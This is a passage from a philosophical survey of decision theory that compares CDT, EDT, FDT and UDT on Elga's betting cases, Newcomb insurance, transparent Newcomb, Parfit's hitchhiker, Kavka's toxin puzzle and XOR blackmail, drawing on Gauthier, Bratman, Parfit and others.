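In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves a result that explains why these repairs keep conflicting with each other. Elga considers every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it, including EDT and the standard versions of CDT.

Suppose the agent affirms L by raising her hand and denies it by lowering her hand. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that she raises it. In Betting on the Laws, she should raise her hand if she thinks L more likely true than false. In a second problem, "Newcomb on the past", she cares greatly that H be true and slightly prefers to lower her hand. Lowering it dominates, just as two-boxing does. Elga shows that no theory of this kind can recommend both acts:

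1. If she raises her hand and L is true, H must be true. So L is at most as probable as H, supposing that she raises it.
2. To recommend lowering her hand however much she cares about H, a theory must not make H more probable on the supposition that she raises it than on the supposition that she lowers it.
3. If she lowers her hand and H is true, L must be false. So H is at most as probable as the falsity of L, supposing that she lowers it.

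These steps imply that she is at least as likely to tell the truth by denying L as by affirming it. So a theory that follows dominance in Newcomb on the past cannot require her to affirm L.

EDT avoids the conclusion of Elga's proof by rejecting dominance. Williamson and Sandgren's approach avoids it by using impossible worlds, since the proof uses only possible ones, though Elga notes that this gives up fairly basic assumptions. He also mentions letting the method of supposition vary with the decision, so that the agent holds the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past. McNamara develops such a theory in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, on the grounds that the meaning of "if I had done otherwise" already varies with context. Elga worries that some decisions combine both kinds of bet. He does not choose among the options, and says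 he wishes he didn't have to.

The proof challenges CDT, but a case in Schwarz's 2014 post is awkward for EDT. The agent has strong evidence for L and for a claim about the early universe. Together, the two claims entail that she will lower her arm. Lowering it signals that she accepts both claims, and raising it signals that she rejects their conjunction. If she raised it, the conjunction would have to be false, so her signal would certainly be true. EDT therefore recommends raising it, even though she has strong evidence for the conjunction she would be rejecting. This seems less damaging to EDT than Betting on the Past is to CDT, because anyone who followed EDT's recommendation would be right.

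### What FDT recommends

An FDT agent's choice in Betting on the Past depends on whether she thinks P depends on the output of her decision procedure. There is a good argument that it does. The past leads her to take Bet 2 only by producing a brain that runs the procedure and outputs "Bet 2". So if she supposes that the procedure outputs "Bet 1", she must also suppose that the past led her to take Bet 1, which would make P false. On this view, she takes Bet 2 and gains $1.

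This verdict is less secure than FDT's verdict to one-box in Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's predictor modelled the agent's decision procedure before filling the box, but nobody was running that procedure in 10 million BC. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares denies that he personally can control the past. He thinks his decision procedure controls the future that follows each of its instances, which includes the predictor's box but not the remote past. If P were a long list of possible particle arrangements, a different output might change what follows from an arrangement without changing which arrangement was actual. P would then stay fixed, and an FDT agent would take Bet 1. FDT has no general method for deciding between these two answers.

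Betting on the Laws is easier for the FDT agent. The laws do not depend on her procedure's output, so she affirms L. She may have to suppose an output that the past and the laws rule out, but FDT already requires such impossible suppositions in Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* also contains a bet that does need a predictor. In "Newcomb insurance", the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing one box or two, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The bets are fair if the predictor is 75% accurate. Neal gives the total payoffs:

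| Plan | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Each plan that ends with a bet on "right" is $50 worse, in both columns, than the plan with the opposite box choice and a bet on "wrong". But if the predictor is 80% accurate, betting "right" after choosing the boxes has an expected value of 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, so CDT and EDT agents both bet that way. A CDT agent who decides one step at a time therefore carries out a plan that CDT would have rejected at the start. Two-boxers object that one-boxers could have done better whatever the prediction was, and Ahmed replies that the same is true of this CDT agent.

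Neal replies that the problem cannot arise without a predictor who simulates the agent's thoughts. He starts with a CDT agent who chooses a whole plan in advance. She must choose between the two plans that end with a bet on "wrong", and this choice is unstable, like the choice of city in Death in Damascus. Neal imagines her pressing a button to switch between the plans until a hidden timer runs out, so her final choice depends on exactly when she last pressed it.

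If she regards that choice as random and independent of the prediction, she can't also believe that the predictor is 80% accurate. She is indifferent between the two plans only if she thinks each prediction is 50% likely, and a random choice then matches the prediction half the time. To do better, the predictor would have to foresee the timing of her button presses, which might depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of her thoughts. He thinks statistics about similar people could support an ordinary Newcomb problem but would not be enough here.

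Neal also assumes that a simulation this detailed would be conscious, so the agent cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, her choice causes the prediction. With a nearly perfect simulation, taking one box and betting "right" is worth close to $125 and is the only ratifiable plan. CDT and EDT then agree, and nobody can tell her that she could have done better.

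Neal's impossibility argument works best against agents who keep changing their minds. A CDT agent who foresees that she will bet "right" compares only the two plans that end that way. If she starts out thinking that the predictor expected one box, she takes one box, and if she starts out thinking it expected two, she takes two. Either choice makes her more confident that she was right about the prediction. Neal doubts that a careful thinker would let her first impression decide her choice, but an agent who did might be predictable from ordinary statistics. She would still get $50 less than she would have from the plan that dominates hers.

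## Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes one box because her choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains. If that box is transparent too, she sees the contents before she chooses, so her choice is no further evidence about them. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, while FDT still recommends taking one.

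Gibbard and Harper discussed a case of this kind in 1978. The version that Yudkowsky and Soares use comes from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full and must decide whether to take both or only box B.

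### Why the prediction is conditional

A simpler rule would be that the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take one box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, find this rule in earlier papers by David Gauthier and Frank Arntzenius. It breaks down because the agent can see the forecast and respond to it. There are four policies she might follow:

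| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Result under the simpler rule | Average winnings under Drescher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | Only "one box" can come true | $990,000 |
| Takes one box | Takes both | Either forecast comes true | $990,010 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Only "both" can come true | $11,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one box | Neither forecast comes true | $10,010 |

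An agent with the last policy does the opposite of whatever forecast she sees. No predictor can be right about her, so the simpler rule is inconsistent with a predictor who is reliable about everyone. An agent with the second policy makes either forecast true, so the simpler rule doesn't determine whether she finds a million. Christopher Meacham kept the simpler rule and excluded contrary policies. Drescher's rule works without this restriction, because the predictor can forecast what any agent would do on seeing a full box, even if she never sees one. MacDermott and colleagues generalize this to say that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's policy, not on her act.

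People who find box B empty therefore can't prove the predictor wrong. They may say they would have left the $1,000 if it had been full, but nobody has tested that. The Arbital page *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* makes this point and also specifies that the predictor must be fallible. If the predictor were infallible, an agent looking at a full box would have to consider what follows from taking both boxes, which the agent knows to be impossible.

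A visible forecast can also reveal information about more than the agent's choice. Arbital describes an agent who has until the end of the day to choose and resolves to take one box if and only if the stock market rises. If she finds box B full, the predictor must expect a rise, and she can borrow heavily to bet on it. The forecast might be worth more to her than the million. A well-specified version of the problem has to rule out such schemes.

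### What each theory recommends

CDT and EDT agents both start by updating on what they see. When box B is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only box B is worth $1,000,000. Both agents take both boxes, the CDT agent because her act cannot empty box B and the EDT agent because she is already certain that the box contains $1,000,000. If the EDT agent learned that she was about to take both, she would conclude that the predictor had made a mistake, not that the box was empty.

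An FDT agent instead treats what she sees as an input to her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the procedure's output on "full" and its output on "empty" as separate variables. When she sees a full box, she sets the output on "full". If she supposes a different output, she also supposes a different prediction, and therefore different contents in the box in front of her.

Let *q* be her probability that she would take both boxes if box B were empty. If her procedure returns "one box" on seeing a full box, the predictor fills box B with probability 0.99 and the agent gets $1,000,000. Otherwise she faces an empty box and gets $1,000 with probability *q*:

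0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*

If her procedure returns "both", the predictor fills box B only by mistake:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

The FDT agent sees that box B is full and takes only that box. If it had been empty, she would have taken the $1,000, because the prediction doesn't depend on what she does in that case. The correct value of *q* is therefore 1.

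The calculation varies one output of the agent's procedure while holding the other fixed. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* asks what justifies this when an FDT agent is already supposing something mathematically false. FDT has no general answer, but it still recommends one-boxing here, because one-boxing is worth at least $990,000 and two-boxing at most $11,000, whatever value *q* takes in each calculation.

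### How an observation can depend on a choice

The agent sees a million dollars in box B, yet when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that box B is probably empty. She trusts her eyes and doesn't expect the money to vanish. She reasons that the predictor had to work out what her procedure returns on seeing a full box before deciding what to show her. If it returns "both", the predictor most likely left the box empty, and her body is acting on the procedure's output for an empty box. The output for a full box would then matter only through the prediction.

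A reader defended FDT to Schwarz by arguing that the person who seems to face the choice may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, whom the predictor is considering. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

The defence is stronger if the predictor runs a conscious simulation, as Neal supposed in his discussion of Newcomb insurance. Leaving the $1,000 costs the agent that amount if she is real, but brings the real agent about $1,000,000 if she is the simulation. Even a CDT agent would leave it if she cared about the real agent's winnings and thought she had more than about a 0.1% chance of being simulated. But the predictor need not work this way in the standard story, and an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even if she is certain she is real.

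MacDermott and colleagues attribute FDT's verdict to its "updatelessness", meaning it evaluates policies without conditioning on what the agent has seen. Versions of CDT and EDT with this feature also take one box here, although the CDT version still defects against a twin. A version of FDT that conditions on seeing the full box takes both boxes.

Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, complicates this diagnosis because, according to Arbital, it recommends taking one box even without the updateless feature. An agent following it accepts that the box is full, but reasons that it would have been empty if her decision procedure had returned "both". Her choice therefore depends on whether she holds the contents fixed when she compares her options, and an agent can learn from an observation without holding it fixed in this way.

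### Prior commitment

Before the prediction, CDT and EDT agents would both want to bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they saw a full box. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that this would raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, only the CDT agent would want to bind itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an act worth binding oneself to is also worth performing unbound. With transparent boxes, their argument therefore counts against EDT as well as CDT.

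A contract also helps an EDT agent only if she understands the whole situation before she sees the boxes, as the forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out. If she first hears of the game while looking at the million, it is too late to commit herself.

Another post, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, replies that someone can reward a disposition even if the act it leads to is unreasonable. A two-boxer may envy a one-boxer's disposition, because it led the predictor to supply the million, but she doesn't envy the choice to leave $1,000 behind. Ideally, she would have the disposition when the predictor made its prediction and then unpredictably take both boxes.

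A CDT agent can therefore want the contract beforehand and still take both boxes if she has no contract, as in the ordinary problem. But she can't count on finding the box full and then taking both, because the predictor will usually foresee that she would. That policy averages $11,000.

### Paying not to look

Economists commonly hold that a rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off. A case that Isaacs and Levinstein call "Optional Newcomb" shows that EDT violates this principle. The box that may hold the million is opaque again. Experimenters will reveal its contents before the agent chooses how many boxes to take, unless she pays them $1. The predictor has forecast both whether the agent will pay and how many boxes she will take, and has put the million in the box only if the forecast was that she would take one.

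An EDT agent knows that if she learns what is in the box, she will take both boxes whatever it contains. With a 99% accurate predictor, she expects $11,000 if she lets the experimenters tell her. If she stays ignorant, she will take one box and expect $990,000 minus the $1 fee for not being told. She therefore pays the fee, and would still pay it if it were nearly $979,000.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gets a similar result for agents who act in several steps and may look into the box for free. Evidential agents refuse to look. Causal agents are indifferent, because they will take both boxes either way. The argument from the value of information is therefore a problem for EDT but not for CDT. An FDT agent keeps her dollar, since seeing the million wouldn't change her choice.

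Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they find Optional Newcomb less troubling than cases in which an EDT agent pays only to receive better news. In Optional Newcomb, the agent pays a dollar to protect herself against a later choice that she already considers a mistake. She would rather commit to one-boxing for free, but the problem doesn't let her. The argument is therefore largely a variant of the one from prior commitment, since the information hurts her only because of how she responds to it.

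### Wealth, and the case for taking both boxes

The argument from wealth usually favours EDT over CDT, but in the transparent problem it counts against both. Suppose 10,000 agents would leave the $1,000 if they saw that box B was full, another 10,000 would take it, and all 20,000 would take it if box B were empty.

| On seeing a full box, would | Box B full | Box B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
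| Leave the $1,000 | 9,900 agents get $1,000,000 | 100 agents get $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | 100 agents get $1,001,000 | 9,900 agents get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the last column as the strongest reason to leave the money, and say that it makes the other two arguments persuasive. They admit that they are somewhat tempted to take both boxes, but note that 99 out of 100 agents who would give in to that temptation never see a full box.

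The agent can see the million in box B. It is hers whichever act she chooses, and the predictor has gone. If she will never play again, leaving the $1,000 doesn't help her reputation, and she already has any benefit that comes from being the sort of person who leaves it. Lewis made a similar point about the ordinary problem in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), where he argued that two-boxers never have a choice between taking the million and leaving it. With transparent boxes, the agent doesn't have to reason about what might be in box B, because she can see that taking only that box leaves her $1,000 poorer.

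Schwarz calls FDT's recommendation "insane" for this reason, and he disputes that FDT agents do better. He would compare agents who face the same decision, however they came to face it. Among those who see that box B is full, the ones who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. He says that CDT agents also do better when box B is empty, but under Drescher's rule FDT agents take the $1,000 too, so both do equally well.

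A commenter objects that a CDT agent could never see a full box if the predictor were infallible, and that Schwarz is therefore comparing FDT agents with people who cannot exist. Schwarz replies that his predictor is fallible. At 99% accuracy, one two-boxer in a hundred leaves with $1,001,000.

Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and that an engineer designing an agent might care about this. He denies that this is the right test of a rational choice, but admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. The average seems the right figure for someone choosing a policy before the prediction, but it is much less clear why it should matter to someone who can already see what the boxes contain. Critics of FDT later made this point more forcefully with a case in which the agent can see a bomb and will die if she follows FDT.

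Yudkowsky and Soares answer that intuitions about the full box are unreliable, because many people who would take both boxes would also pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, which has the same structure.

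## Parfit's hitchhiker and the toxin puzzle

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to him. He will have no way to make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The question is what she should do if she reaches the city safely.

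A CDT agent keeps her money, because paying costs $1,000 and can't affect a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent also keeps hers. She already knows that she is in the city, so paying would be evidence only that she will have $1,000 less. If either agent foresees this in the desert, she can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her there.

The driver leaves a CDT agent in the desert only if she foresees that she won't pay, because he detects lies and not future acts. A CDT agent who hasn't thought ahead may sincerely expect to pay. The driver then believes her and rescues her, but at the cash machine she changes her mind and keeps the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by assuming that the agents are smart enough to know what they would do on arrival.

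An FDT agent pays. If she supposes that her procedure returns "refuse" in the city, she must also suppose that she foresaw this in the desert and that the driver probably noticed. A UDT agent also pays, because she follows the policy that looked best before she knew whether the driver would take her.

### How accurate the driver must be

Suppose death is worth $0, rescue is worth $1,000,000, and the driver judges passengers correctly with probability *p*, whether or not they are honest. An agent whose policy is to pay the $1,000 fare expects *p* × $999,000, and one whose policy is to refuse expects (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. At 99% accuracy, these come to $989,010 and $10,000. Paying is the better policy when *p* is above about 0.50025, which is barely better than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, paying remains better for any fare up to about $989,900.

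The driver's two kinds of error need not be equally common. If he always believed honest passengers, paying would be the better policy as long as he caught more than one liar in a thousand. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki page *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. This makes it more realistic than most cases with a predictor, since many people can sometimes tell when a stranger is lying.

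### The match with transparent Newcomb

Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to taking one box when both boxes are transparent and full.

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|
| Driver judges whether she would pay in the city | Predictor forecasts whether she would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box |
| She finds herself in the city | She finds box B full |
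| She pays and has $999,000 | She takes only box B and has $1,000,000 |
| She refuses and has $1,000,000 | She takes both boxes and has $1,001,000 |
| Driver leaves her, and she has $0 | Box B is empty, and she takes the $1,000 |

Each outcome on the right is worth $1,000 more than its counterpart on the left, so the two policies differ in value by the same amount in both problems and break even at the same accuracy.

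The stories still differ in two ways. First, an agent who sees an empty box can still take or leave the $1,000, while a hitchhiker who is left behind has nothing more to decide. This doesn't affect the calculation, because the predictor ignores that choice. Second, and more importantly, the hitchhiker hears the terms before the driver decides, so she has a chance to commit herself to paying. CDT and EDT agents would both want to do this, for example by giving him a watch to hold as a deposit, and they die only if they can find no way to commit.

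### Why someone might pay the driver but take both boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that framing may explain why people judge the two cases differently, since the story of the boxes draws attention to the money and the story of the desert draws attention to dying. They also mention the moral overtones of the hitchhiker case, where an agent who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. They cite no survey to show that people do judge the cases differently.

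Their distrust of these intuitions is reasonable if framing fully explains them, but gratitude and promises can also give the hitchhiker a reason to pay that has no counterpart in Newcomb's problem. If breaking her word would trouble her more than losing $1,000, paying is the best act under both CDT and EDT once she reaches the city, and she can honestly promise to do it. Someone who pays the driver and takes both boxes may therefore be following CDT in both cases.

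The story tests the theories only if the passenger doesn't care about the driver or about keeping her promise. Yudkowsky's version, which the AI Alignment Forum page quotes, makes both people perfectly selfish. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, and he watches the passenger's face as she answers his questions.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, removes the moral element from a similar story, adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first if he expects help in return, but the farmer is about to retire to Florida, is indifferent to his neighbour, and has no reputation to protect. Once he has received help, returning it would only leave him worse off. Gauthier avoids the word "promise" because of its moral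 connotations, and speaks instead of a sincere "assurance".

An agent who would still pay in these versions has the intuition that Yudkowsky and Soares need. If the wish to pay disappears along with the gratitude, the original story is not evidence against CDT or EDT.

### What Parfit concluded

The philosopher Derek Parfit's original version of the story, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), was less dramatic. A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers a passing stranger a great reward for driving him home. He is "transparent", meaning that he can't lie convincingly, and "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that he wouldn't pay once he was home. The stranger can see this, so the man spends the night in the desert.

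Parfit considers the objection that the man could decide to keep his promise, since that decision would be better for him. He answers that people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do.

Parfit was discussing the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. He did not conclude that paying is rational. On this theory, the man has good reason to make himself trustworthy if he can, but he would still act irrationally each time he kept a promise at his own expense. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and does not think it counts against the theory.

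Parfit argues that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire and keep. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him crazy for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, and it would be irrational to reverse its effects while the robber was still there, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

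This directly challenges Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from prior commitment, but the robbery is an imperfect parallel. The robber leaves because he sees that threats won't work on the man, and any harm the man does to himself while drugged has no bearing on that decision. The driver stops because he expects the hitchhiker to pay him later, and the dispute is about whether paying is rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think it would be strange if people had to hide the correct theory of rationality from loved ones who might adopt it and do worse. Parfit had already considered such theories, which he called "self-effacing". He thought it natural to hope that the best theory would tell people to believe it, but saw no reason to assume it would. A theory of rational choice could be true even if everyone would be better off believing another one.

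### A million dollars for an intention

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case in which the reward depends on a mental state. A billionaire shows the agent a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will determine whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and she can change her mind once she has the money.

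The agent cannot win the money by planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight, because then she does not intend to drink at midnight. Her son suggests giving herself an independent reason to drink, for instance by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Her daughter, a lawyer, points out that the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. The agent then remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes that earlier winners were the people who drank. But nobody has received the offer before, or, in Kavka's alternative, past winners drank less often than past losers.

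The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker wants to be paid, but nobody benefits if the agent in the toxin puzzle drinks the toxin, so neither gratitude nor fairness gives her a reason to drink it. The toxin puzzle also raises, more clearly than the hitchhiker case, the question of whether someone can intend an act that she expects to have no reason to perform.

Kavka answers that the agent can't form the intention to drink, or at least that doing so would be extremely difficult. If intentions were commands that people gave themselves, she could give the command at midnight. He thinks they are instead dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself. The million-dollar prize gives her a reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka compares intentions to beliefs. A large reward for believing something false doesn't enable a person to believe it,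 because evidence constrains what people can believe. Similarly, he thinks reasons for acting constrain what people can intend.

### Gauthier's case for drinking

Gauthier agrees that a rational agent can't intend what she thinks it would be irrational to do. But he concludes that drinking the toxin must be rational, because otherwise rationality would prevent her from getting what she wants.

In Gauthier's argument, the best outcome for the farmer would be to give a sincere assurance, receive help and then not return it. Gauthier accepts that this could happen, but denies that the farmer can plan it, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to honour it. The best plan the farmer can choose is to give the assurance and then honour it, and Gauthier takes this to be a sufficient reason to honour it when the time comes.

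An opponent could say that harvesting alone is the best a rational farmer can do, just as a poor liar does worse than a good one. Gauthier replies that being rational is not a limitation like a lack of talent. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her according to her reasons. If choosing well by those reasons predictably makes her life go worse, he thinks, the account of her reasons is mistaken. He therefore judges a way of deliberating by its whole effect on the agent's life, including the options it opens and the acts it selects.

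This does not commit him to keeping every assurance. He would break a promise to meet someone for a trivial purpose if he had forgotten that he needed the time to prepare for an important interview. But if he offered $100 for something worth that much to him and then learned that the seller would have accepted $50, he would still pay the $100, because he does better than if he had made no offer. By his test, an agent should honour an assurance if, when the time comes, she expects that doing so will leave her better off than if she had never given it, and not otherwise.

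The hitchhiker passes Gauthier's test if she pays, since losing $1,000 is much better than dying. The agent in Kavka's puzzle passes if she drinks, since a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. If the scanner failed and no money arrived, drinking would leave her worse off than if she had never formed the intention, so the test would allow her not to drink. The test also normally rules out acting on a threat that has failed.

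Gauthier also imagines an agent who could convince the billionaire only by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth that would release the toxin in the morning. A million dollars would be worth both the bad night and the day's illness. He argues that it must then be rational for her to make up her mind to drink and avoid the night on the couch.

Kavka could accept all of this except the last step. The agent would gain a great deal by ensuring that she drinks, but an agent who is already bound to drink has no choice to make in the morning. An unbound agent still has to choose, and she can see that the money is already hers. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects both Gauthier's argument that a rational intention makes the act rational and another argument that treats the intention as a promise to oneself.

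Parfit challenges the same inference with the case of a man who has good reason to make himself ignore threats, and who then refuses to hand over a coconut although he knows the refusal will kill him. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) reports that Gauthier once accepted that the refusal was rational but later revised his view. Under the test in *Assure and Threaten*, the refusal is not rational, because the man would have been better off without the commitment. Drinking the toxin is still rational under this test, because the agent who drinks still ends up better off.

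### Bratman's appeal to regret

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, agrees with Gauthier that it can be rational to stick to a plan when another act has come to look better, but disagrees with him about the toxin puzzle. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) explains that people need plans because they have limited time to think and need to predict what they will do. Plans could not serve these purposes if people constantly reconsidered them.

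Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, applies this idea to a woman who values working after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. When someone offers her a second, she briefly prefers to drink it. Bratman calls following a policy merely because one has adopted it "policy worship". But she knows that she will regret the second glass if she drinks it and will be glad if she refuses it. Bratman thinks this can make it rational for her to stick to the policy.

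Under Bratman's condition, as stated in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), the agent would be glad at the end of the plan to have stuck to it and would regret having abandoned it. The condition doesn't support drinking the toxin, because an agent who drinks it is ill and no richer, while one who leaves the vial alone is healthy, has a million dollars and has nothing to regret. Bratman also holds that an agent shouldn't form an intention unless she expects that it will be rational to carry it out, so she can't rationally form the intention to drink.

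Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, distinguishes two versions of this second requirement, called the linking principle. The weak version forbids an intention that the agent expects she should reconsider and revise, while the strong version forbids one that she should revise if she did reconsider. The weak version may let Kavka's agent win the prize, because she could form the intention and drink if she could reasonably go through the next day without reconsidering. But she will have hours to think, nobody else depends on her plan, and reconsidering would save her a day of pain, so it seems that she should reconsider.

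Bratman's view explains why willpower can be rational without requiring anyone to drink the toxin for no benefit, but it implies that a selfish hitchhiker will be left in the desert. She would not regret keeping her money once she is home, so she has no more reason to pay than to drink the toxin, and the driver can predict this. Gauthier would count that as a failure of the view. Bratman's defenders can answer that regret matters because it reflects what the agent will care about later, and a selfish agent will not care that she cheated the driver.

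### What makes the intention impossible

Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, reviews several explanations. One is that a benefit of having an intention is the wrong kind of reason for forming it. But people seem to form intentions for such benefits. For example, someone torn between two options may settle on one tonight so that she can stop thinking about the matter and get on with urgent work.

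Kavka argues that the agent cannot intend to drink the toxin because he foresees no good reason to drink it. Alfred Mele gave a counterexample in 1992. Ted is cursed to drink any toxin he comes across, and he can control only whether he does so intentionally. His intentions persist unless he finds a sufficient reason to drop them. Ted has no good reason to drink, but he can form the intention and win the million, because he will drink anyway and so will have no reason to change his mind. Mele concludes that ordinary people cannot form the intention because they believe they won't even try to drink.

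Rudy-Hiller thinks this belief needs explaining. People can intend to do things that they consider bad for them, as when someone gives in to temptation, so an intention does not require a good reason. But the agent must not rule out having some motive that could explain the act. Ted expects to have such a motive, while an ordinary agent expects to have none, so she believes she won't try.

An agent's decision theory affects whether she meets these conditions. If she thinks it will be rational to drink, expects to act on that judgement and therefore expects to try, she meets the conditions set by Kavka, Mele and Rudy-Hiller. None of their accounts shows that an agent who accepts Gauthier's theory would fail to win the prize. They disagree with him about whether her reason for drinking would be a good one.

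### What the four theories recommend

The formulas for CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT evaluate acts or policies, but they don't determine whether an agent can choose to form an intention. If an agent could form the intention at midnight as it could press a button, all four theories would recommend doing so. The theories disagree about whether to drink the toxin the next afternoon, and that disagreement affects what each agent can intend the night before.

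Suppose the illness is as bad for the agent as losing $10,000. In the afternoon, a CDT agent doesn't drink the toxin, because drinking can't affect a payment that has already gone through. An EDT agent who has checked her account doesn't drink it either. Both can predict at midnight that they won't drink, so neither can form the intention to, and neither gets the million. Before midnight they would pay to bind themselves to drink, but the contract forbids it.

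An EDT agent might avoid looking at her account so that drinking could still be evidence that she had the intention and received the money. She would drink if drinkers were more likely to have won by over one percentage point, since that difference would be worth more than $10,000. But she can usually remember what she intended at midnight. Once she takes that memory into account, drinking gives her little further evidence, much as noticing the urge to smoke removes the evidence that smoking would otherwise provide in the smoking lesion problem.

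Whether an FDT agent drinks depends on what the scanner detects. If her intention at midnight comes from correctly working out what her decision procedure will return in the afternoon, then supposing that it returns "don't drink" means supposing that the scanner found no intention to drink. Drinking is worth $990,000 to her and not drinking is worth nothing, so she drinks. She can also form the intention without any tricks, because she expects to carry it out. A UDT agent reaches the same result by comparing, before midnight, the policies of drinking and not drinking.

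If the scanner detected something that did not depend on what she would do in the afternoon, such as a surge of determination, an FDT agent would not drink the toxin. Kavka's remark that past winners drank less often than past losers might suggest such a scanner, but those people may have understood themselves poorly or made decisions differently than she does, so their record doesn't show whether her own intention depends on her later choice. To determine that, we would need to know how accurately she can foresee that choice.

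The scanner doesn't have to be perfect. Wapner (2024) replaces it with a fallible lie detector that tests the agent's stated intention, which makes the puzzle even more like the hitchhiker's problem. Wapner cites estimates that current methods recognize both true and false statements about 70% to 80% of the time. At 75% accuracy, an agent who truthfully says that she will drink, and then does, expects $740,000 after subtracting the cost of the illness, while one who lies expects $250,000. A policy of drinking would be better even if the illness were as bad as losing almost $500,000.

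## Blackmail problems and paying for good news

In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent chooses the act that is good news and ends up rich. A different predictor can charge her for good news instead. David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that it recommends acts because they indicate that things are already going well, even when they do nothing to improve things. The evidential decision theorist Richard Jeffrey saw no difference between indicating a good outcome and bringing it about. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow quotes his remark that an agent may as well rank acts as news items, "for you make the news".

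Lewis objects that EDT recommends acts that are real evidence of good fortune but don't bring it about. This is different from recommending self-deception. Isaacs and Levinstein accept Ahmed's point that an EDT agent would not take a pill to make herself think everything was fantastic.

### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an artificial agent that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. He then asks for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. His message explains all this. An EDT agent pays the $100 million because, given the message, refusing would mean that there is a scandal and it will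 lose $150 million. Before the message arrived, its expected loss from the scandal was only $600,000.

The better-known version concerns a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains that he has sent it only because exactly one of these statements is true:

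1. She has no termites, and she will pay when she receives the letter.
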